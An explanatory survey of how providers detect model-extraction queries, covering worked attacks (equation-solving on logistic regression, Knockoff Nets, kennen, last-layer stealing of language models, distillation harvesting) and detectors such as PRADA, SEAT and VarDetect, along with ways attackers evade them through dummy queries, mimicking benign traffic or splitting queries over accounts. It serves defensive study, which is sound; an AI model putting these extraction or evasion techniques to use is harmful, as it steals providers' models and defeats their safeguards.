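# Detecting probing queries so that a deployed model can refuse service before it is extracted

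## What is a probing query, and what can it extract from a model?

Companies that train machine-learning models often sell access to them while keeping the models on their own servers. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, a row of figures or a question in plain English, through an API (application programming interface) and gets an answer back. The customer never sees the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or its architecture (the arrangement of layers containing those numbers). Researchers call such a model a black box.

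A model's answers carry information about the model. An extraction attack uses them to learn the model's design or parameters, or to train a copy of it, called a substitute model. A probing query is an input that someone sends for this purpose. A benign query comes from someone who uses the service as its owner intended. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring queries, perturbing outputs and limiting access among the protections open to a provider. Monitoring requires a detector, which is a classifier or statistical test, separate from the protected model, that labels queries or groups of queries as benign or suspicious. The service can then refuse to answer the suspicious ones.

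Whether a detector has anything to work with depends on what the attacker is after, since different goals call for different inputs.

### What attackers are after

Some attackers want to know how the owner built the model, including which kinds of layers it has, which training algorithm produced it and how much data went in. These facts can be trade secrets, and they also make later attacks easier. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) optimised a single image so that classifiers of handwritten digits would label it "1" if they contained a max-pooling layer (a layer that shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small patch) and "0" if they did not. On classifiers not used in the optimisation, the label from this one query was correct about the layer 94.8% of the time.

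Other attackers only want a model that does the same job as the original, whether or not it works the same way. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) sent photographs to image classifiers, recorded the predictions and trained a substitute on the resulting pairs. The photographs were random and came from a different distribution than the target's training data, and the substitute could have a different architecture. The researchers made a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API for as little as $30. An attacker with a copy can stop paying for queries and can also use it to practice fooling the original, such as a spam filter.

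With language models, an attacker may also want to harvest the answers as training data. Training a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher" is called distillation, and doing so without authorisation is a distillation attack. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small laboratory version, in which a teacher model answered 5,231 school-level maths problems and a smaller student was trained on the worked solutions. Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that some models write out before answering, are especially valuable because the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. Harvesting tolerates more errors than copying a classifier does, because the student only has to improve at something rather than match the teacher everywhere, and the attacker can discard bad answers before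 training. Providers of large language models report such campaigns against their own services.

### Why answers leak parameters

A small model shows the leak exactly. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, takes d input features, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of d features, w the list of d weights and β the constant. Suppose the service returns p to many decimal places. Anyone can undo the squeezing:

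ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and knows the left-hand side from the answer, so each query gives one linear equation in the d weights and β. Solving for these d + 1 unknowns takes d + 1 queries, provided that no equation follows from the others (that is, the vectors (x, 1) are linearly independent).

When d = 2, an attacker can recover the whole model with three queries. The attacker sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the service returns 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Undoing the squeezing gives 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, up to rounding. These are the values of β, w₁ + β and w₂ + β, so β = 0.5, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1.

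Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, ran this attack on logistic regressions for six two-class datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested, both held-out records and random points. At Google's prices at the time, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in a single batch, which leaves a detector very little time.

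Withholding the probabilities slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. If the service returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker can move an input along a line until the answer flips, which locates a point on the boundary where w·x + β = 0, and repeat this in each dimension. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for this method, some 50 times as many as with exact probabilities. Another method, which retrains a substitute model and queries the points where the substitute's predictions are least certain, reached over 99% agreement with the target model using 827 queries.

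The same idea extends to neural networks, but the equations are nonlinear, so the attacker has to solve them approximately. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Nobody expects to recover billions of parameters this way, but an attacker can extract one layer of a large language model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, which revealed that their internal vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries, respectively.

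The reason is again linear algebra, which *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) sets out step by step. A language model condenses its input into a vector of h numbers, then multiplies this vector by a matrix to get one score for each word-piece in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and h is much smaller, so the list of scores can vary in only h independent directions. Once an attacker has collected scores for more than h suitably varied prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can find h by counting the independent lists, then use further algebra to recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates.

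The attack cannot recover weights below that layer. In a toy network, Khilar could alter 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without changing any output, so no number of queries from that network's range of inputs would determine them. Many providers have since restricted the token probabilities that the attack relies on.

### Crafted queries and ordinary inputs

This algebra works with ordinary inputs. Forty-one real customer records would be enough for the logistic regression, as long as they gave independent equations. Some attacks still use crafted queries, which an algorithm has built or optimised for the purpose, while others reuse ordinary inputs such as photographs from a public collection. What a detector can pick up depends on which type of query the attack uses.

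Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, offer a clear case of crafting. Their attacker sees only labels and has few images to start from, for instance ten of each handwritten digit. The target labels these, and the attacker trains a first, rough substitute. Each image x then gives rise to a new one:

x′ = x + λ · sgn(J(x))

J(x) gives, for each pixel, how the substitute's score for the image's label would change if that pixel grew brighter. sgn keeps only the sign of each change, and λ sets the size of the step. The new images concentrate on directions in which the output is changing, where the substitute has most to learn. The attacker queries the target model for their labels, retrains the substitute on the enlarged set and repeats the process. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Substitutes failed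 to learn from random noise used as a replacement.

Images made this way have two distinguishing features. Nearly every pixel is changed by a step of equal size, which a pen or a camera wouldn't produce, and each new image lies a predictable distance from the one it was made from. A single-query detector, which judges each input by itself, could learn to spot the equal steps, but only a sequence detector, which judges many queries together, can spot the predictable distances.

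An attacker who worries about detection can send ordinary inputs that look like other users' queries, and may lose little accuracy by doing so. With 100 ordinary digit images, Oh and colleagues inferred twelve design choices with an average accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 34.9% for guessing. Optimising the images raised the accuracy to 80.1%, but they note that it also makes the attack easier to detect.

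Copying a classifier can take more queries with crafted inputs than with existing images. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that attacks that generate all their inputs from scratch need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. The Knockoff attack is strongest when the attacker's images resemble the target's own training data, according to *D-ADD* (2025). This is a problem for the defender because the inputs that make the best copy also look the most like normal use.

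*How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), which proposes a different kind of defence, assumes such an attacker, who chooses a set of queries beforehand, sends them in random order and mimics benign traffic to get past detectors. Its threat model separates attackers by whether their queries share the subject matter of the target's training data. A picture of furniture sent to a bird classifier may stand out, but a single picture of a bird does not. The same is true of harvesting a language model, since a maths problem reads the same whether a pupil or an attacker typed it. In these cases the detector has to rely on patterns across many queries, such as their number, their range of topics or the accounts they come from.

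### The refusal rule and its errors

A detector reduces each input x to a score s(x), a number that rises with suspicion, and the service compares it with a threshold τ:

refuse if s(x) > τ; otherwise answer

The score might be the output of a neural network or a distance from known benign inputs. A sequence detector uses the same rule, but x is a window of queries or an account's whole history.

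Two rates describe how well the rule works. The true positive rate is the share of attacking queries that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign queries that it wrongly flags. For sequence detectors the unit is the window or the account. With invented counts:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing queries | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign queries | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

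The true positive rate is 180/200, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 100/10,000, or 1%. Raising τ makes the service more lenient, so it might refuse only 120 of the probing queries and 10 of the benign ones, for rates of 60% and 0.1%. Neither rate is very informative without the other at the same threshold, since a service that refuses every query has a true positive rate of 100%.

Refusing service can protect a model only if probing differs from normal use in some way that the detector measures. If an attacker draws queries from the same distribution as honest customers, s(x) exceeds τ equally often for both groups, so the true positive rate equals the false positive rate for any score and threshold. Better training cannot help the detector separate the two groups. That requires a different kind of evidence, such as how many queries an account sends.

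The alarm also has to come before the attacker has enough answers to succeed. A single answer was enough for the max-pooling layer, while the average logistic regression took 41 and a Knockoff copy took thousands. A sequence detector that needs 100 queries before its first decision could interrupt a Knockoff attack early, but it would usually miss the extraction of a logistic regression altogether.

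Finally, the service must rarely refuse honest users, who send far more queries than attackers do on most services. At the 1% rate in the table, a business that sends 1,000 benign queries a day would be refused about ten times a day.

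## How can a classifier recognise a probing query from a single input?

A single-query detector can refuse an attacker's first query because it needs no earlier ones for comparison, but it must judge each query from the input alone. Researchers built several such detectors for image classifiers between 2017 and 2019. Those classifiers are tiny by today's standards, but the experiments show fairly clearly which probing queries a detector can recognise from a single input.

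### An attack that optimises its own images

The image that revealed a max-pooling layer came from kennen, a family of attacks by Oh and colleagues. The attacker trains many networks of known design and learns how each design affects a network's answers.

Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The networks differed in twelve respects, such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the portion of MNIST used for training. After dropping the less accurate ones and combining some of the others into ensembles, they had 11,282 models. They used 5,000 of these to train the attack and another 1,000 as unseen targets. Training the classifiers took 40 days of graphics-processor time.

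In the kennen-o variant, the attacker sends the same 100 randomly chosen MNIST images to every network. Each answer is a list of ten probabilities, one per digit, so every network yields 1,000 numbers. A second model, the metamodel, learns to predict the twelve design choices from these numbers. To attack a new network, the attacker sends it the same images and passes the answers to the metamodel.

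The strongest variant, kennen-io, optimises the images as well. Let f be one of the attacker's own networks, y its true design, x₁ to x₁₀₀ the images and m the metamodel. The attacker looks for the images and the metamodel that minimise

average over all f of L(m(f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀₀)), y)

where L adds up the prediction errors on the twelve design choices. The attacker trains the metamodel first, then alternates between adjusting the pixels and retraining the metamodel. Adjusting the pixels requires gradients, which the attacker can compute because every f in the average is the attacker's own network. The target only has to answer the finished images.

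With 100 queries, kennen-io reached an average accuracy of 80.1%. Its optimisation only requires pixel values to stay between black and white, so the images don't have to look like digits.

### A classifier trained on the crafted images

Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018), in *MLCapsule*, used this weakness to build a detector. Their paper is mainly about running a protected model in a secure enclave on the customer's own device, but the detector is an ordinary image classifier that would work equally well on a server. They built it as follows:

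1. They generated 4,500 crafted images with kennen-io and labelled them malicious, then added 4,500 real MNIST digits labelled benign.
2. They set up a small convolutional network. It slides ten 5×5 filters over the image, keeps the largest value in each 2×2 patch, and repeats this with twenty filters. The result passes through a layer of 50 units to two outputs, one for "malicious" and one for "benign". If the filters use no padding at the image's edge, the network has about 21,000 parameters.
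3. A softmax function turned the two outputs into probabilities that sum to 1.
4. They trained the network to minimise cross-entropy, which for each image is −ln(probability given to the correct label). A crafted image that the network rates 99% likely to be malicious adds about 0.01 to the loss, while one that it rates 1% likely adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the training.
5. They tested the finished detector on 500 new crafted images and 500 new MNIST digits.

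The detector labelled all 1,000 test images correctly. In the refusal rule, s(x) is the probability of "malicious", and choosing the larger output is equivalent to setting τ to 0.5. At that threshold, the true positive rate was 100% and the false positive rate was 0%.

This is why Hanzlik and colleagues could propose denying service at the first crafted image. The detector needs no history, so the service can check an image before the protected model answers it. The kennen-io metamodel needs 100 answers as input and would get none. Detection wouldn't have to be perfect. If a detector flagged each crafted image independently with 90% probability, two in a row would get through only 1% of the time. Detection would have to be much more reliable against an attacker who needs just one answer, as in the max-pooling example, and a detector that has to wait for a second query would be too late.

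### How much the perfect score proves

The detector was trained and tested on images from the same attack. Hanzlik and colleagues point out that kennen-io is not designed to be "stealthy" and that a future version could be much harder to detect. For example, an attacker could add a detector's score to the quantity being minimised, giving up some accuracy to produce images that the detector lets through. The attacker would need the detector or a good imitation of it, and the experiment did not include such an attacker.

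MNIST also makes detection easy. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) studied a different threat, evasion attacks, in which someone alters an image so that a classifier misreads it. One such attack leaves stray white specks on the digits. A clean MNIST digit is usually a single connected white shape, so the researchers counted the white regions in each image. This crude detector reached an AUC of 0.97. (AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random attacking input scores higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.) Success on digits may not carry over to photographs. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, reports that one statistical detector that worked on MNIST had essentially no power on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

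The benign half of the test was also easy. All 500 images came from the same collection as the training images, whereas customers would send badly lit scans, crossed-out digits and occasionally upside-down pages. Even if customers sent only clean MNIST digits, 500 images are too few to show that the false positive rate is close to zero.

### What ordinary images still reveal

An attacker facing this detector could fall back on kennen-o, whose queries are unmodified MNIST images. The detector would presumably let them through, since it let through all 500 MNIST images in the test. Oh and colleagues' results show how little the attacker would lose:

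| Design choice | Guessing | 100 ordinary images | 100 optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling layer present? | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Dropout used in training? | 50.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Filter size | 50.0% | 84.6% | 97.7% |
| Number of convolutional layers | 33.3% | 67.1% | 80.3% |
| Training algorithm | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Portion of the data used | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
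| Average of all twelve | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

On average, ordinary images preserve about 85% of the attack's advantage over guessing: (73.4 − 34.9) / (80.1 − 34.9). The attacker's choice of images also hardly matters. When Oh and colleagues repeated kennen-o with 100 different random selections, the accuracy varied by about one percentage point, so a defender can't detect the attack by watching for a particular set of images.

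The approach also works on photographs. Oh and colleagues took 19 publicly available photo classifiers from five families of architecture and tried to identify the family of a network they had held back. They succeeded 90.4% of the time with 100 ordinary photographs and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing.

Kennen-o depends on detailed answers. Its accuracy fell to 39.5%, barely above guessing, when the target returned only its top label, though a full ranking of the ten digits, without probabilities, still gave 69.7%. Crafted images are much less sensitive to the top-label restriction. A single optimised image per design choice averaged 52.7% from the top label alone. In these experiments, a service that returned only labels and also caught crafted images would therefore have reduced the attacker's accuracy to near guessing, which neither measure achieved alone.

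The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the target's training data. *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested kennen on networks trained on cartoons, sketches or photographs. When the attacker's networks had trained on cartoons, accuracy was about 80% if the target had too, but about 40%, close to guessing, if the target had trained on another style. The paper then introduces an attack that requires knowing only the target's list of categories. The attacker trains networks on several styles of image that cover those categories, then queries the target with images from the same collections. The attacker doesn't craft these queries either, but some may be in a style that the target's customers would never send.

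### Photographs from the wrong domain

A detector can look for that kind of mismatch. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier designed to detect Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries the protected model with random natural photographs, most of them unrelated to the model's subject.

They started from a 101-layer network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They kept its parameters fixed and trained only a new last layer, a logistic regression that turns the network's internal description of a picture into the probability that the picture comes from outside the protected model's domain. The benign examples were the protected model's own training images, and 90,000 ImageNet photographs stood in for the attacker's queries. On the bird classifier, a 34-layer detector trained from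 scratch caught 95% of attacking photographs but refused 18% of benign ones. A pretrained network of the same depth, with only its last layer trained, caught 93% and refused 11%, and the 101-layer version refused 7%.

Atli and colleagues tested the detector in front of five classifiers, using held-out benign images and 10,000 new ImageNet photographs:

| Protected classifier | True positive rate | False positive rate |
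|---|---|---|
| Retina scans, 5 stages of disease | 99% | 1% |
| Road signs, 43 types | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 96% | 4% |
| Birds, 200 species | 93% | 7% |
| Caltech, 256 mixed categories | 63% | 44% |

The results were almost the same when the attacking images were 20,000 photographs from OpenImages. The detector had not trained on that collection, so this is better evidence than the MLCapsule test. The detector also judges each picture on its own, so attackers can't evade it by spreading their queries over many accounts.

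Some of the separation may come from how researchers assembled the collections rather than from what the pictures show. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them sevenfold for a network that takes 224-pixel images blurs them. Atli and colleagues note that cars in CIFAR-10 look identifiably different from cars in ImageNet. A detector that had learned to spot blur would score well on these collections but refuse an honest customer's sharp photograph of a car.

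The detector fails when the attacker's photographs resemble the customers', as happened with Caltech, where 42% of the categories also appear in ImageNet. Atli and colleagues also tried three existing detectors on Caltech. At the same false positive rate of 44%, two of them caught more of the attacker's photographs (87% and 88%), but at a more tolerable rate of 5%, all three caught only 5% to 13%. General-purpose classifiers are therefore hard to protect this way, since almost any photograph is a plausible query.

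An attacker can also create the overlap deliberately, for example by collecting bird photographs to copy a bird classifier. Atli and colleagues argue that detection would then be no better than chance, and that the same limit applies to every method that looks for out-of-domain inputs. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers can't find suitable pictures, given search engines and commercial data vendors.

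### Modelling benign inputs alone

Both detectors described so far learned from examples of queries to refuse. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018) used no such examples in *When Not to Classify*, a follow-up to the evasion paper with the same main title. Their method, ADA-RE, learns how the protected classifier represents benign images internally and flags images that don't fit.

The basic version works as follows. The defender passes the benign training images through the classifier and records the outputs z of one of its internal layers. For each class c, the defender fits a probability density f(z | c), which says how typical a given z is of that class. When a new image arrives, let d be the class that the classifier chooses and s the other class for which z is most typical. The detector then forms two pairs of probabilities for d and s:

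P = f(z | d) and f(z | s), rescaled to sum to 1

Q = the classifier's own probabilities for d and s, rescaled to sum to 1

The suspicion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

s(x) = P_d · ln(P_d / Q_d) + P_s · ln(P_s / Q_s)

The detector's score measures disagreement between the class probabilities suggested by the classifier's internal features, P, and those it outputs, Q. In an invented example with the classes "3" and "8", in that order, a clean image of a "3" gives P = (0.95, 0.05) and Q = (0.98, 0.02), and the score is about 0.02. If someone alters the image until the classifier labels it "8", Q might become (0.1, 0.9) while the internal features still look mostly like a "3", with P = (0.8, 0.2). The score then rises to about 1.36. The full method combines scores from several layers and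 gives more weight to pairs of classes that the classifier seldom confuses.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Papernot and colleagues' attack, which alters real images by shifting every pixel by a step of equal size. They used 150 MNIST digits as starting points and five rounds of queries, the last with 2,400 images. This attacker submits images in batches, so the researchers combined the scores within each batch. Averaging the scores gave an AUC that levelled off near 0.95. Splitting each batch into groups of five and raising the alarm if any group's score exceeded the threshold worked better. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* reports an AUC of 0.97 or higher on MNIST, and similar values on CIFAR-10 for the later rounds and larger batches.

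ADA-RE scores images one at a time, but these results are for batches, each either all attack or all benign. A live service would first have to work out which queries belong together. The paper aims to detect attacks before they yield enough information to be useful, but Wang and colleagues measured detection only from the fourth training stage onwards. By then the substitute model was already 69% accurate, and evasion attacks built with it succeeded 80% of the time.

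ADA-RE cannot detect an attacker who sends real, unaltered images from the right domain, because the features of those images are typical of their class. An attacker who knows how the detector works can also craft images to evade it. Miller and colleagues tested this for evasion attacks on CIFAR-10, with the false positive rate set at 14%. At the best attack strength, about 25% of attempts fooled both the classifier and the detector. When the attacker ignored the detector, 19% of successfully altered images went undetected. The 25% rate is only modestly higher, but it is far too high for a defence that has to stop an attack at the first image.

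The detector also wrongly flags some honest users more often than others. In another CIFAR-10 test, it flagged 8% of benign images overall but 16% of those the classifier got wrong. Customers with difficult images would be the most likely to be refused.

### Known attacks or benign inputs?

A defender must either train a supervised classifier on labelled examples of attacks and benign inputs, or model benign inputs alone. A supervised classifier learns whatever separates the two sets, so it can be very accurate when new attacks resemble those in its training data. Modelling benign inputs alone requires no assumption about attacks except that they will look unusual.

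Evaluations of supervised detectors tend to overstate how well they work. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) observes that researchers generally use the same fixed algorithm to create the training and test attacks, as in the MLCapsule experiment. Miller and colleagues describe a supervised detector of evasion attacks that did not transfer well to attacks outside its training set. Its best reported result, against a strong attack on CIFAR-10, was a true positive rate of 81% at a false positive rate of 28%. Their own benign-only detector caught the same share of attacks while wrongly flagging 12% of benign images.

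Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) make a more general case for benign-only modelling in *Adversarial Learning*. Defenders may have no captured examples of an attack, and attackers can vary it in too many ways for synthetic examples to cover. Some probing queries can also be detected without attack examples. For instance, some extraction attacks use points drawn at random from the whole input space, which look nothing like any class of legitimate input. Each point is suspicious by itself, even if the attacker spreads them over many accounts.

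Atli and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. On the bird classifier, they compared their supervised detector with three methods that need no labelled out-of-domain images. At the same false positive rate of 7%, the supervised detector caught 93% of the attacker's photographs, while the other methods caught 19%, 48% and 54%.

A later experiment helps to explain the disagreement. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, compared a benign-only detector with outlier exposure, a method in which the defender trains the protected model to be unsure about a stand-in collection of unusual images. For digits, the stand-ins were Japanese characters. SAME instead trains a network to fill in hidden parts of benign images, then scores each query x by how badly the network's reconstruction x̂ matches it:

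s(x) = α · ‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α) · ‖F(x) − G(x̂)‖²

F is the protected model, G is a copy of it trained on reconstructed images, and α balances the two terms. The first term detects unfamiliar images but misses slightly altered versions of familiar ones, because these are easy to reconstruct. The second term detects these altered images, because F and G give different outputs for them.

| Protected model and attacking queries | AUC, outlier exposure | AUC, SAME | Benign images SAME refuses when it catches 95% of attacking ones |
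|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, altered digits | 0.587 | 0.933 | 27.4% |
| MNIST, digits from another collection | 0.918 | 0.994 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered photographs | 0.745 | 0.809 | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs from another collection | 0.774 | 0.840 | 44.0% |

The stand-in characters were little use against altered digits, which they don't resemble. Atli and colleagues' stand-ins worked because Knockoff Nets actually sends varied photographs from public collections. Labelled examples are therefore useful to the extent that the defender correctly guesses what the attacker will send.

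Benign-only modelling did better than outlier exposure in all four comparisons, but it was still far from usable on photographs, where SAME would have had to refuse more than half of all benign ones to catch 95% of the altered ones. SAME got its best result in the second row, where the attacking queries were handwritten digits, like the benign ones, and it told them apart because they came from a different collection. An honest customer's digits would also come from a different collection, so a detector that learns "benign" from one tidy dataset may refuse honest customers. The benign examples therefore need to come from real traffic.

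Detectors trained only on benign inputs still involve some guesswork about attacks. Xie and colleagues added the second term of their score after finding that the first missed altered images, so knowledge of an attack shaped the design even though the training data contained no attack examples. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* notes that settings such as the size of the reconstruction network are very hard to choose without labelled attacks, and that using labelled attacks to choose them makes the method supervised.

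Benign-only calibration has also been applied to language models, where a probing prompt can be identical to a benign one. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) sets its threshold by comparing samples of benign traffic with one another, but it scores whole windows of queries rather than single inputs.

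## How can a detector judge a series of queries when each one looks ordinary?

Evidence that is too weak to judge one query can become strong over a hundred. On the Caltech model, for example, Atli and colleagues' classifier for out-of-domain photographs flagged 63% of the attacker's photographs and 44% of benign ones. Suppose the service refused any account with at least 54 flags in its first 100 queries. If the flags were independent, this rule would catch about 97% of attackers and refuse about 3% of honest customers. Over 500 queries, with the cut-off halfway between the average counts for attackers and honest customers, both error rates would fall to roughly 1 in 100,000.

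Real queries aren't independent, though. If the detector misclassified pictures from a customer's camera, it would flag nearly all of them, and a longer history would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built a detector that measures how far each query lies from the same client's earlier ones, and takes no account of what the query looks like. The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Pixel values are bounded too, so Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's images to be roughly normal.

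Attackers who craft their queries choose these distances. Papernot and colleagues' attack changes each pixel by a fixed step λ, which Juuti and colleagues give as 0.1 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If all of them change, each crafted image lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its original, so the distances cluster at that value.

For each client, PRADA works as follows:

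1. The protected model assigns the new query x to a class c. PRADA keeps a set G_c of the client's earlier queries in that class. If the set is empty, x becomes its first member and the remaining steps wait for the next query.
2. Otherwise, PRADA finds the smallest distance between x and any member of G_c and adds it to a list D, which covers all classes.
3. If this distance exceeds a cut-off T_c, x joins G_c. The cut-off is the mean minus the standard deviation of the distances at which earlier members joined, and it never goes down. It keeps near-duplicates out of the set and so saves memory.
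4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes W, the statistic of the Shapiro–Wilk normality test, on the rest.
5. If W is below a threshold δ, PRADA raises the alarm.

The test statistic is

W = (a₁·d₍₁₎ + … + aₙ·d₍ₙ₎)² / ((d₁ − d̄)² + … + (dₙ − d̄)²)

Here d₍₁₎ to d₍ₙ₎ are the distances in ascending order and d̄ is their mean. The constants a₁ to aₙ are based on the average positions of n sorted values from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are spaced like a normal sample and drops as they depart from that spacing.

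In a toy example of the algorithm, a client sends four real digits, all of which the model classifies as "3", followed by one crafted version of each. The distances between the real digits are invented.

| Query | Distance to nearest stored query | Cut-off T afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, real | none | 0 |
| 2, real | 6.4 | 0 |
| 3, real | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 4, real | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 to 8, crafted | 2.8 each | 2.2 |

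The seven distances give W ≈ 0.72. An honest client with distances of 5.2, 6.0, 6.6, 7.0, 7.4, 8.0 and 8.8 would get W ≈ 0.997. With δ at 0.95, only the first client sets off the alarm. (The real algorithm would wait for more than 100 distances, since W means little on seven.)

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on queries to a digit classifier and a road-sign classifier. The table gives the number of queries each attacker had sent when PRADA detected the attack. The "random target" attack, which they devised, alters each image in large steps towards a randomly chosen class.

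| Protected model | δ | Papernot's attack | Random target | Tramèr's line search | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 120 | 130 | 5,560 | 0% |
| Road signs | 0.87 | 430 | missed | 5,020 | 0% |
| Road signs | 0.94 | 430 | 440 | 5,020 | 0.1%, leaving out driving sequences |

PRADA tends to raise an alarm after an attacker changes tactics. The digit attackers sent 100 real images before their first crafted one, and the line-search attacker sent thousands of random points before it began to search. In most cases, PRADA raised the alarm within a few dozen queries of the change, but it had already let the earlier queries through.

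The false positive rates are counted per run of 50 queries and come from 30 simulated clients who each sent 6,000 randomly chosen images. The rates are somewhat optimistic because Juuti and colleagues chose the threshold that gave no false alarms on these same clients. They also simulated a car that photographs each road sign 30 times as it approaches. Pictures of one sign lie close together and pictures of different signs lie far apart, so the distances don't look normally distributed even though the client is honest. At δ = 0.94, the setting that catches the random-target attack, these clients set off many false alarms. An operator who serves cars would have to choose a lower δ and miss that attack.

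An attacker who knows the algorithm can also send dummy queries to fill in the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that hiding 1,600 queries from Papernot's attack on the digit classifier takes another 14,274. Across attacks and models, the dummy queries numbered between three and ten times the original queries. The researchers made this estimate by manipulating the distances directly. When they tried to produce actual images with the right distances, four simple strategies failed, so a real attacker may need more dummy queries than estimated. An attacker can avoid the test altogether by splitting the queries among enough accounts.

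The more serious gap is with attackers who don't craft their queries. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) retested PRADA on queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. After 500 queries, it caught 96.7% of attackers who used Papernot's method, but only 4.4% and 1.6% of those who used Knockoff Nets with photographs from two other public collections. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, PRADA's AUC for the two Knockoff attackers was 0.126 and 0.277 after 1,000 queries. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the attackers' distances usually looked more normal than the honest users' did.

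### Similar pairs and fingerprints

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, looks for crafted queries more directly by counting pairs of similar images within an account. Its similarity encoder, which Zhao and colleagues describe as adversarially trained, is a neural network that turns each image into a vector and learns to place an image and a slightly altered copy of it close together. An account with too many close pairs is suspicious, since an honest customer seldom sends the same picture again with small changes. Across 13 collections of benign images, SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that attackers can evade SEAT by sending natural photographs that don't resemble one another, as Knockoff Nets does.

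Comparing every new query with every old one becomes slow on a busy service. Blacklight, which Huiying Li, Shawn Shan and colleagues published in 2022, compares hashed fingerprints instead. It rounds pixel values coarsely so that tiny changes disappear, then slides a short window along the pixels and hashes each segment into a short code. A small selection of these codes forms the image's fingerprint. Nearly identical images share most of their segments and therefore many codes, while unrelated images share almost none. The service looks up each code in a table, which stays fast as the number of images grows, and one table can cover all accounts. Blacklight targets evasion attacks that send many slight variations of one image, so it has nothing to match when every photograph is different.

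### Comparing an account with typical use

An attacker can avoid near-duplicates and still send a mix of inputs that no customer would. VarDetect, from *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), compares a user's whole mix with the protected model's training data. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code (here 32 numbers) and reconstructs the image from it. Half of the images used to train the autoencoder came from the protected model's training data, and the other half were the same images blended with random noise. Training pulled the codes of clean images towards (0, …, 0) and those of noisy images towards (5, …, 5). Pal and colleagues used no attack examples in training because they expected other unusual images to have codes near those of the noisy images, and plots of the codes confirm this.

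VarDetect keeps each user's latest 100 queries and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between their codes and those of the training images. MMD measures how far apart two collections are. The researchers tested VarDetect on classifiers of clothing, house numbers and road signs. They simulated attackers who sent random noise, crafted images or ImageNet photographs, and two honest users, one of whom sent pictures from categories the classifier had never seen. With the threshold at 0.5, VarDetect flagged every attacker and neither honest user. There is little room for error in the threshold, though. At 0.25, VarDetect flagged the user with unfamiliar categories on clothing and road signs, and at 1.0, it missed the attacker with ImageNet photographs on road signs and house numbers.

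Pal and colleagues let the operator choose VarDetect's threshold. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set it using only benign data and found that VarDetect was slow to detect attackers who query with natural photographs. Its detection rates for the two Knockoff attackers were 0.7% and 16.6% after 100 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 74% and 100% after 500.

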